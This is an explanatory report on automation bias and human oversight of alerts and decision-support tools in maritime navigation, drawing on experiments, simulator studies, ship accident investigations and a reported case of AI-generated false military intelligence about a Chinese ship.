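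Human factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means turning to other work when none does. False alarms reduce compliance, because officers who have checked fifty harmless ships will respond more slowly to the next alert or mute it. Missed threats reduce reliance, because an officer who learns that the software overlooked a ship will go back to watching the radar. In some laboratory experiments, however, false alarms also reduced reliance, apparently because people came to distrust the whole system.

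Officers at sea are much more likely to learn of a false alert than of a vessel the software missed. Checking a false alert usually exposes the error, but when the software misses a smuggler, the smuggler sails on and nobody finds out. Experience therefore gives officers many reasons to distrust alerts but few to suspect that the software has missed something.

This complicates the choice of threshold. In the earlier example, loosening the threshold from 2.33 to 1.28 standard deviations raises the number of threats flagged from 9 to 9.9 out of 10, but produces ten times as many false alerts. Suppose that officers check 80 percent of alerts at the stricter setting and only 60 percent at the looser one because they are tired of false alarms. They would then check about 7 of the 10 threats at the stricter setting and about 6 at the looser one.

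Even an officer who checks every alert may fail to recognise a real threat, because real threats are rare. In experiments on visual search, people look through images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They miss it much more often if it appears in one image in a hundred than if it appears in every second image. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. An officer who has just cleared thirty innocent ships is in a similar position, although ship tracks differ from X-rays. If the software flags 9 of 10 threats and the officer recognises 70 percent of those, together they catch about 6 of the 10.

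A good ranking should reduce this effect as well as save time. With about 7 threats in the top 20, as in the earlier example, an officer would find one about every three checks.

### Advice from AI

Most of the classic experiments used simple aids that signalled an event or indicated which button to press. Newer studies use AI advice on harder judgements, and some compare it with advice from a person. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet made a first identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The first answer let the researchers see who switched after the advice. The comparison with a human analyst helps separate deference to machines from deference to any adviser.

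The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military training may be the reason, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. People who choose West Point may already differ from others, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute questionnaire for a little course credit, with no ship or aircraft at stake.

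Language models may make advice more persuasive because they supply an explanation with the answer. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* warns that a fluent explanation may seem credible even when its reasoning is weak. The concern is reasonable, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether generative models increase automation bias, so the size of the risk from written explanations of ship alerts is still unknown.

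*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, most of which reported benefits from combining people with AI. However, the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A reported benefit may also mean only that doctors did better with AI than without it, even if the AI alone would have done better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance. But clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

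### When the pair does worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measured this difference across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each comparison as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

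Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was a little larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and judging an alert is a task of that kind. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant.

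Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI to start with (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that another team, Cabrera and colleagues, had run using the same interface and equally accurate AI. Two of them show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
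|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, a person who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling a machine that can tell them apart.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let a be the share of cases that the software gets right, w the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and c the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the two together is then:

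a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w

The person and software together are more accurate than the software alone only if (1 − a)w is greater than ac, where a is the software's accuracy, w is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and c is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The more accurate the software is, the better the person must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to improve the result. If the software is right 73 percent of the time, w must be more than 2.7 times c. If it is right 90 percent of the time, w must be more than nine times c.

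For rare threats, the calculation also has to include the harm from each kind of error. Suppose that dismissing a real threat does 100 times as much harm as acting on a false alert. With 9 real threats and 100 false alerts, relying on the officer's judgement does less harm than acting on every alert only if the officer rejects false alerts at more than nine times the rate of real ones. An officer who wrongly dismisses 5 percent of real threats would have to reject more than 45 percent of false alerts. The officer can probably do that when many false alerts have an obvious explanation, such as a pilot stop.

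The meta-analysis is a limited guide to ships because its experiments varied enormously in their results and few resembled a watch on which almost nothing happens. The experiments also ended in 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so a person's involvement probably now lowers accuracy on more tasks. On the other hand, the person and the AI usually both judged the whole case, and only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task. An officer who has heard a captain's radio call can correct mistakes that the software could not have avoided.

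### Bias or sensible reliance?

Following a machine that is usually right can be a good strategy. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can make better decisions by always following it. This raises the question of why a person is involved at all, unless for ethical or legal reasons.

Skitka's experiment shows that a person may add little to an automated aid's accuracy. A student who did only what the aid said would have responded correctly to 88 of the 100 events. Students with the aid averaged 88.7. They caught some of its mistakes but made almost as many new ones on events it had announced correctly.

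The students' commission errors still count as automation bias, because they knew the gauges were always right and had no reason to follow an instruction that contradicted the gauges. Evidence at sea is rarely so clear. Radar can also be wrong, so an officer who trusts an alert over a doubtful echo may be judging correctly.

Checking also takes time away from other work. If an aid is wrong 6 percent of the time, a check that would reveal the error is worthwhile only when the error would do more than about 17 times as much harm as the lost time. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, it would have to do more than 1,000 times as much. A sensible person will therefore check good software less often and miss a larger share of its rare mistakes. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with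 aids of varying accuracy. That finding can't establish bias by itself, since sensible reliance would produce the same pattern.

Relying on the absence of an alert can be sensible for the same reason. Only one of the 9,891 unflagged ships in the example was a threat. If missing it is 100 times as bad as investigating an innocent ship, an officer who was certain to spot it could investigate only about 1 percent of the innocent ships before the extra work outweighed the benefit. That changes once there is outside evidence of a problem, such as a cable company's report of a fault.

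The most telling sign of bias is a failure to respond to new evidence. A flagged ship in the example has odds of about 1 to 11 of being a threat. Suppose coastal radar then shows it at anchor in its usual place, and that this is 20 times as common among innocent flagged ships as among real threats. The odds fall to 1 to 220. An officer who has seen the radar and still puts the odds at 1 to 11 is giving the alert too much weight. A colleague without access to the radar might also send a patrol boat and find a harmless ship, but that would not be a sign of bias.

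## What do studies of navigators and shore operators show?

Most people in the experiments on automation bias were students, cadets or doctors. Ship's officers and shore operators can rely on years of practice and a set of traffic rules, so they might handle a machine's output differently. Researchers have tested them much less often, usually in simulators and in small groups. They have mostly studied whether these professionals like a tool and how it changes their work, and rarely what they do when the tool is wrong.

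### Seeing another ship's planned route

In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested a European service that lets ships share their routes. They measured what navigators did as well as what they said. Officers using the service can see the next seven waypoints of another ship's route on their electronic chart. It can also calculate where two ships will meet if both keep to their routes and current speeds. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, had worried that officers would start to judge the risk of collision from the chart alone.

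Twenty-four experienced navigators took part, half at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and half at Southampton Solent University. They sailed in groups of three, with each navigator in charge of one ship, through six traffic scenarios of about 30 minutes each. In half of the 48 runs, their charts showed the shared routes. The researchers then replayed the logs and counted breaches of the COLREGs, which they defined as actions against the rules within 3.5 nautical miles of another ship and less than 12 minutes before the closest approach.

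| | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in crossing scenarios | 2 | 8 |
| Breaches in meeting and overtaking scenarios | 0 | 3 |
| All breaches | 2 | 11 |
| Average distance when taking action | 3.6 miles | 4.1 miles |
| Average closest approach afterwards | 0.9 miles | 1.1 miles |

With shared routes, the navigators broke the rules more often, but they also acted slightly earlier and passed slightly further apart. No ships collided.

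A likely explanation is that the navigators acted on the other ship's plan, whereas the COLREGs assign duties according to how ships are actually moving. When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. Suppose a ship approaches from starboard, but its shared route shows that it will turn away in two miles. The navigator who should give way concludes from the route that the ships will not meet, and carries on. That works if the other ship turns, but its officer may have left the planned route to avoid a fishing boat without updating the shared version. The chart then still shows the old turn, and the ships may be on a collision course with neither giving way.

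In one scenario, set in the Dover Strait, the shared routes could suggest that no close approach would develop, although relying on them might break the rules. In another, south of the Isle of Wight, radar tracking showed no close approach, but the planned routes took all three ships to the same point. The designers had intended the service for this kind of longer-range planning, not for avoiding collisions at close range.

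In the group discussions, the navigators agreed that officers should use the service only for long-range planning, and 14 of the 24 rated the risk of over-reliance as high or extremely high. Yet 17 said they would trust the shared routes most of the time or always, and 17 thought it likely that navigators would shift from radar and lookout to the chart when judging the risk of collision. In 48 of 71 questionnaires completed after runs with the service, the navigator reported basing a decision on it. Knowing about the risk of over-reliance evidently did not prevent the breaches.

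The experiment does not establish automation bias, though. The shared routes were plans that a navigator could reasonably take into account. The researchers also counted a breach even if the ships had agreed on the manoeuvre by radio. They recorded the radio traffic but did not analyse it by scenario, so they could not tell whether navigators had agreed on manoeuvres or only assumed them. People in simulators also sometimes try out a new tool in ways they would not risk at sea.

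The researchers considered the numbers too small for statistical conclusions. If breaches were equally likely in both conditions and independent of one another, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2 percent of the time. However, three navigators shared each run, and one bad manoeuvre can provoke another, so such a split would probably occur by chance more often than that.

### Advice on which way to turn

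Shared routes leave the choice of manoeuvre to the navigator, whereas Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the marine technology company Wärtsilä, suggests a change of course or speed. AIM projects the other ships' paths from their present course and speed, then searches for a manoeuvre that keeps the navigator's ship clear of them. The navigator can simulate the manoeuvre on the chart to see how the traffic would develop.

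Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, tested AIM with 19 Swedish men, seven of them fourth-year students. Each sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes, some with AIM and some without, alongside two other participants. The results come from group interviews, so they show what the navigators thought of the advice but not whether it made their sailing safer. Before the trial, 15 of the 19 said they felt positive or very positive about automated decision support, so the group was probably more receptive to it than most crews.

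AIM usually suggested what the navigator already had in mind, and the participants liked it most when it did. One called it a "buddy" and another a "co-pilot". If a suggestion clashed with their plan early in a scenario, they quickly dismissed the system, and some considered it dangerous. They were more tolerant of later mismatches if the early suggestions had matched their plan.

If a suggestion matches the officer's own judgement in the first few minutes, that is weak evidence that the next one will be right, and a poor basis for deciding how much to rely on the system. Officers who stop using the system after one early disagreement miss any good advice that follows, and those who have come to like it may excuse a mistake.

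Agreement with AIM can also give officers more confidence than it should. If a navigator expects the ship ahead to hold its course, AIM's result will probably match, because its calculation uses the same assumption. Both will be wrong if the ship turns, and comparing them could not have revealed the error.

The participants pointed out that AIM works out what is best for one ship without considering how the others will have to deal with each other. All of the navigators thought an algorithm could not have seamanship, which for them included judging how one's own actions affect other ships. Several wanted to know how AIM had arrived at its suggestions, and compared it to a black box. Some feared that navigators would take shortcuts and lose skills. Nearly all thought that officers would still need a thorough education in navigation, and that knowledge of the COLREGs might matter even more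 with such a tool, because someone has to check its suggestions.

For technical reasons, AIM in this trial used AIS data without radar. The researchers considered this acceptable because the simulated sea had no wind or current. This setup meant the trial could not show whether navigators would notice AIM using a false AIS position that their own radar contradicted.

### How shore operators recognise trouble

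Operators on shore learned to notice ships in trouble without anomaly detection software. Riveiro and Falkman (2014), in *Detecting anomalous behavior in sea traffic*, interviewed and observed operators at three maritime control centres and examined video recordings of real incidents. They described how operators reason about unusual behaviour and recommended that designers support that reasoning with data mining and visual displays. Their study is useful for understanding the work, but it doesn't measure how many anomalies the operators caught.

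Later workshops identified some of the signs operators use. Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025), in *Assisting anomaly detection in maritime shore-based operator work*, played recordings of incidents to four VTS operators and a manager. The operators watched the on-screen lines that show each ship's course and speed. They compared a ship's speed with the speed they expected for its size and type, and checked its position in the channel.

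They also listened for signs of trouble on the radio, such as a crew that did not repeat a message back, two ships that misunderstood each other while agreeing on a manoeuvre, and slow or unclear speech. Operators use a ship's first call to form an impression of its crew. If the officer sounds alert, speaks clear English and reports the right details at the right place, the operator is likely to judge the ship low-risk.

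These cues make radio a valuable independent check on alerts from AIS or radar data. New services could weaken this check if they replace conversation with data.

### More contact, but fewer radio calls

Aylward, Johannesson and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of low-level automation navigation functions upon vessel traffic services*, studied what happens when ships share their routes with the shore as well as with each other. Professional mariners in linked simulators sailed more than 30 ships through the English Channel or the southwestern Baltic. Each scenario lasted 90 minutes. In two weeks of baseline runs, the people at the VTS stations could contact ships only by radio. In two further weeks, 16 VTS operators could also exchange text messages with ships, review their planned routes, send them better ones, predict congestion and set an alert for any ship that left its route.

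| | Radio only | With the new services |
|---|---|---|
| Radio contacts | 313 | 192 |
| All contacts | 313 | 449 |
| Contacts started by the shore | 160 | 317 |
| Obvious misunderstandings | 20 | 11 |

Operators with the new services contacted ships more and had fewer misunderstandings. The researchers think that text messages probably explain most of the drop in misunderstandings, because a crew can reread a message and does not have to make it out over a noisy channel. But nearby ships cannot learn from a private message as they can from overhearing a radio call, and the operator cannot hear from a typed reply that an officer is exhausted.

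However, the comparison is weak because different people did the work in each condition. Members of the project team ran the VTS stations in the baseline weeks, and the 16 operators took over only when the new services were introduced. All 16 were using the services for the first time, so some of the extra contacts may reflect curiosity. The operators had more time to experiment in the quieter Channel scenario, and total contacts rose more there than in the crowded Baltic.

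The operators used the function that most resembles an automated alert only four times, because they had little time to learn it and were busy with traffic. For each ship, they had to set how far it could stray from its route before an alarm would sound. Even so, 11 of the 16 rated the function in the questionnaire afterwards. It was called "enhanced monitoring", and the VTS instructor suspected that operators had taken the name to mean their monitoring in general, so their ratings are almost no evidence about the alert.

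The operators also lacked time to check routes. The ships shared 480 planned routes, more than the operators could sort through. The observer saw them review a route 96 times, although he may have missed some quick looks.

### Whose alert is it?

Vessel traffic services and ship reporting systems cover only about a tenth of Sweden's 3,218-kilometre coastline. Praetorius and colleagues developed a concept for software that would monitor the rest and alert a shore operator to a ship at risk. Four operators tried it in two short scenarios, a grounding and a collision, in which the screen highlighted the danger and displayed a suggested solution. They were positive about the idea, and one thought that an automatic call to a ship could be useful at four in the morning because it would give a tired operator time to prepare a better call.

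But the operators also asked who would be responsible. A VTS operator currently watches a fixed area. If an alert concerned a ship outside it, the operator might have to stop watching the ships inside it, and two emergencies could happen at once. The operators wanted rules on which to deal with first. They also doubted whether they had the legal mandate to do what the software proposed. A VTS in Sweden can only inform and advise, but the suggested solutions relied on ships following instructions from shore.

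The operators were equally concerned about unexplained assessments. They wanted to know how the software had identified the anomaly and what information its suggestion was based on. Without this, an operator has little basis for judging whether a suggested turn is safe, especially in unfamiliar waters. The operators proposed a timeline that they could slide back to see what the ship had done before the alert, and recordings of the earlier radio traffic. Both would let an officer look at the evidence instead of relying on the software's account of it.

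The operators also had too little time to check. The simulated grounding occurred within two minutes of the start, but they wanted 10 to 15 minutes to understand the danger, call the ship, confirm that the crew had understood and see whether the ship turned.

In *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators*, Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues (2025) gave four Swedish operators with 6 to 18 years of VTS experience more opportunity to hand over work. During five scenarios of up to 30 minutes, message windows showed events such as lost AIS signals, ships leaving their routes and traffic congestion. Some messages only gave information, while others suggested an action or offered to contact the ship.

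The operators delegated some tasks to different degrees, but all preferred to warn a ship by radio in urgent cases. One pointed out that the wrong person on board might press "acknowledge" without having understood the message. The operators did not always agree with the assistant's suggestions and could not trace the reasons for them. One also objected that the assistant was delegating tasks to the operator, who could not give it any.

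Correct messages could still interrupt operators' work. While one operator was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor, a window appeared with a reminder that the operator had not looked at another area for 20 minutes. At a quieter time, the same reminder might have prevented an omission error. The windows also appeared on a separate screen from the traffic, so operators had to stop watching the ships to read them.

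Two of the four operators did not usually work in the area that was simulated. The participants said that working in a new area made it harder to tell normal traffic from abnormal. Under the plan to send alerts from the whole coast to existing centres, operators would receive alerts about unfamiliar areas, where they might depend most on the software because they would be least able to check it.

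In both evaluations, researchers simulated the automation by having people control events behind the scenes. Three of the four participants in each had attended earlier project workshops, which may have made them more sympathetic to the idea. The results are useful for identifying problems, but neither evaluation measured how often operators accept a wrong suggestion. Four participants would be too few to estimate that rate, because even if all four rejected a wrong suggestion, the upper 95 percent confidence limit for the share of all operators who would accept it would be 53 percent.

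### An assistant that was never wrong

Surveys reach more people but are less realistic. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) circulated an online survey through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 completed it. About half of these 66 were captains or watch officers, and some were students.

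The respondents looked at still images from two collision scenarios, a simple one and a crowded, ambiguous one. They first wrote what they noticed and what they would do. Then they saw the same images with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores showing how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced the recommendation.

Respondents trusted the assistant cautiously, and their trust did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. They generally disagreed with statements that it was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing confidence in it. Older and more experienced respondents did not trust it significantly less than others. Respondents tended to disagree that seeing the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

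That last answer does not show that mariners resist automation bias. The researchers had matched every recommendation to the correct decision, and the respondents' own answers generally agreed with the expected ones, so most people had no reason to change their minds. The stable trust is unsurprising too, since the assistant was right in both scenarios.

The survey cannot measure automation bias because the assistant was never wrong. To measure it, the researchers would have had to show some wrong recommendations and count how many people abandoned a correct answer to follow them. The format would suit such a test well because each person answered before seeing the advice, as in the West Point experiment.

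In written comments, several respondents expected officers to stop thinking for themselves, and were especially worried that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic. Others pointed out that a failed sensor or a jammed or spoofed satellite signal would lead to wrong advice. Some doubted that the assistant could handle a series of encounters rather than a single one. Some also expected benefits, and one thought officers could use the time saved to consider factors the assistant did not account for.

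Concern extends beyond Antwerp. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports on a study that identified 12 reasons why seafarers in Norway have little confidence in automation. The fear that officers will lose skill is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. A survey about still images can record only what people expect to happen. To test the fear, researchers would have to follow officers who use an assistant for months or years and then compare how well they navigate without it.

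### When the instruments are wrong

Some recent experiments have deliberately given seafarers false information. In the 2025 simulator test with a faulty compass, only 30 percent of 60 seafarers noticed that their ship was slowly going off course. *Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incident* (July 2026) described an experiment in which seafarers in a bridge simulator faced false satellite positions. Researchers gave one group an intervention to improve its situational awareness (its grasp of what was happening around the ship). This group scored higher on a combined measure of performance (p < 0.001), and more of its passages were safe.

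The spoofing result is encouraging, as it suggests that preparation can help officers deal with false data. However, the study compared seafarers who had the intervention with those who did not, so it measures the benefit of preparation but does not show how strong automation bias is among officers.

A false position or heading also differs from a wrong alert. An officer who trusts a faulty compass may not know that anything needs checking. An alert draws attention to a particular ship and includes a conclusion about it, which might prompt a check or make one seem unnecessary. The compass and spoofing experiments are evidence that professionals can miss bad input, but they don't show how often an officer would follow a wrong collision warning or send a patrol boat to a harmless tanker.

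A direct test would put qualified officers on a realistic watch where a known share of the alerts were wrong and the officers could get the correct evidence by radar or radio. A comparison group would see the same traffic without alerts. The test would also need many more people than most similar studies have had. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) had only four experienced mariners for an exploratory study of explained avoidance manoeuvres. If 24 officers each faced one wrong alert and all rejected it, the upper 95 percent limit for the share of officers who would follow such an alert would be about 12 percent. With 66 officers, the limit would be about 4 percent.

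The studies of shared routes, AIM and VTS all form part of one doctoral thesis, *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022). Its projects involved 65 navigators and 16 VTS operators in Sweden and Britain. Aylward concludes that there are gaps between how designers intend people to work with decision support and how they actually work. The shared-route experiment supports this well, since navigators used a planning tool while manoeuvring at close range. But the studies had the same lead author and overlapping research teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unconnected groups, and it would help if more groups did such work.

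Another limit is that the simulator runs were short, lasting between a few minutes and an hour and a half, and something usually happened in each. The operators who tried the digital assistant found the situations realistic but more frequent than in their daily work. On a real watch, an officer may wait hours for an alert, or dismiss dozens of false ones before a ship gets into trouble, and none of these trials reproduced either condition.

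## What do accidents and near misses show?

Simulator trials leave out watches on which nothing seems wrong for hours, but accident investigators study them. Investigators can compare what the instruments showed with where the ship was, and ask what else the officer could have noticed.

### *Royal Majesty*: two estimates with the same error

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island in clear weather. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, and its officers believed they were in the Boston traffic lane, 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

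About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. It does not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second, then showed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

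The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot and marked them as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer and its software did not read that marker. The autopilot's designers had expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or to stop sending. So the autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned line while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship to the west. The error reached 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average drift of half a knot, which nobody on board would have felt.

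The autopilot had an alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. The alarm therefore responded to the difference between the errors in the two positions, not to the size of either error. While the GPS worked, its error was small, so a large difference indicated a problem. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, the two errors grew together. Both positions were eventually miles wrong, but they still agreed, so the alarm did not sound.

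The officers' manual check had the same flaw. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart would agree with the electronic map even if both were wrong.

The officers could have checked the ship's position independently using Loran-C, an older system on the same bridge that used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the grounding site, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady half knot, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

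The officers may have learned from earlier GPS failures to wait for the alarm. They had often seen the signal drop out for a few minutes, which made the map jump and usually set off the loud position alarm. They had worked out by trial and error which button to press first to keep the map steady. On this voyage the map did not jump and the alarm did not sound. In 1980, Wiener and Curry, two researchers whom the NTSB cites, had named the problem of people coming to rely on a backup warning instead of the primary indicator they are supposed to watch.

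During the last three hours, the officers and lookouts had several more chances to discover the error.

| Time | Evidence of a problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | A buoy passed that nobody had identified by eye | The chief officer took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lane |
| About 20:30 | A lookout reported a yellow light; soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action |
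| 21:45 | The next buoy in the lane had not appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veered left, then right | The second officer switched to manual steering |

By coincidence, the first buoy appeared on radar at the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the entrance buoy, but it was probably a different buoy marking a wreck well to the west of it. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. When the master telephoned, the chief officer said he had detected the buoy on radar. He did not mention that he had not confirmed it by eye, and the master did not ask.

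The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lane cannot normally see. The second officer later said he had reported the missing buoy as seen because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have failed to pick it up. He was using one radar, set to a range of six miles. When the master ran to the bridge and set the other radar to twelve miles, Nantucket appeared less than ten miles away.

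Two signs like these can outweigh a very good GPS record, as some invented figures show. Suppose the second officer thought the GPS was badly wrong on one voyage in 1,000. Suppose also that a missing buoy was 20 times as likely if the ship was off course, and high red lights 100 times as likely. The missing buoy alone would shorten the odds against being off course from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1. The buoy and the lights together would make the odds about 2 to 1 in favor of the ship being off course. Even with the missing buoy alone, checking the Loran receiver was worth a few seconds.

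The officers also had a depth alarm, which they normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel. After the accident, investigators found it set to zero, the setting that kept it quiet in port. At three metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the system. None of the officers had served on such a bridge before, and the second officer's preparation was three weeks of learning on the job. In a letter about the accident, NTSB (1997) linked the officers' performance to "error-inducing deficiencies" in the design and to the poor layout of the displays. The autopilot manufacturer's manual had warned that navigators may lose interest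 in overseeing a system that never fails.

### *Priscilla*: warnings from outside the ship

The *Priscilla*, a Dutch-registered cargo ship, ran aground in July 2018 on the Pentland Skerries, a group of rocks off the north coast of Scotland. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer on watch had not been monitoring the ship's position, and that the ship had drifted off its planned track. When he noticed, he chose another route without properly checking that it was safe, and this route took the ship towards the rocks. People on shore saw the danger and warned him by radio, but the ship still ran aground.

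Researchers who study automation at sea sometimes cite this case and the grounding of the *Lauren Hansen*, which Australian investigators examined, as signs of automation bias. Both crews had enough prompting to realise that something was wrong. But the officer on the *Priscilla* would have seen where he was heading if he had looked properly at the chart and the radar, and no false position on a screen misled him. He may have paid less attention because an autopilot was steering, which would make this a case of complacency. A bored, tired or distracted officer could also have made the same mistake on a ship with much simpler equipment.

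The radio warnings are the most useful evidence in this case for judging human oversight. They were an independent check because they came from people who could see the ship's track and were not committed to the officer's plan. The ship still ran aground because the only person who could turn it did not respond in time.

### *Helge Ingstad*: a tanker mistaken for part of the shore

Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* was heading south at about 17 knots through a fjord near Bergen. It was receiving AIS signals from other ships but not sending its own. The tanker *Sola TS* had just left an oil terminal and was moving slowly north with a pilot on board. Its deck lights were still on, which made its navigation lights hard to pick out.

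The frigate's watch had changed shortly before. The officers saw a cluster of lights near the terminal and took it for a stationary object on the shore. The instruments could have corrected this impression, because the tanker was sending AIS and the frigate's radar could also detect it.

The tanker's pilot noticed an unnamed radar echo approaching and asked the local traffic centre at Fedje what it was. The frigate had reported to the centre when it entered the area, but the operator had since lost track of it and could not identify it at once. The pilot learned the frigate's name only about a minute before the collision, and told it to turn to starboard. The frigate's officer still believed the lights were stationary and thought a starboard turn would take him straight into them. He also seems to have thought he was talking to one of the other ships coming up the fjord. The tanker and the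 frigate collided just after four o'clock. Everyone survived, but the frigate later sank.

In its first report on the collision, published in 2019, the Accident Investigation Board Norway found that the frigate's bridge team had made too little use of radar and AIS, and that the traffic centre had not kept an adequate overview of the fjord. The board also concluded that the Norwegian Coastal Administration, which ran the centre, had not adapted the centre's automatic plotting, warning and alarm functions well enough to the operators' work.

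A better alarm might have given everyone more time, but it would not have been simple to set up. Software that used radar could have detected the frigate, which software relying on AIS alone would have missed. But ships in a narrow fjord often pass close to one another and to a terminal, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch this encounter early would also have sounded for many harmless ones, and the operators might have learned to ignore it.

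On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the lookouts saw correctly and the electronic map was wrong, whereas the frigate's officers trusted their eyes when the instruments would have shown their mistake. A rule that officers should always trust what they see over what the screen shows would have prevented the cruise ship's accident but made no difference to the frigate's. Neither bridge crew compared two sources that could fail separately.

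### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In a naval command, an alert may arrive as a written report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

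CNN's account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific responded to CNN's questions, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). What follows is therefore CNN's version of events, unsupported by an official investigation.

An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly concluded that the cargo included parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.

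Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to stop the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) includes passages of CNN's story in which two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and one other source said that military aircraft were already in the air.

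Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

That last judgement is one person's opinion. A boarding might have led to a diplomatic protest and a claim for compensation instead of a war. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not specify where it was bound. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a description of something similar, such as industrial equipment with both civilian and military uses.

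### Why later readers did not catch the error

Several people must have read the report on its way from the analyst to the aircraft. Their agreement could have been valuable if each had looked at the underlying intelligence. If three readers had checked the sources independently, each with a 50% chance of catching the error, it would have got past all three only one time in eight. But if all three read only the finished report, and it contained no sign of the error, the second and third readers would not have made the error any more likely to be caught.

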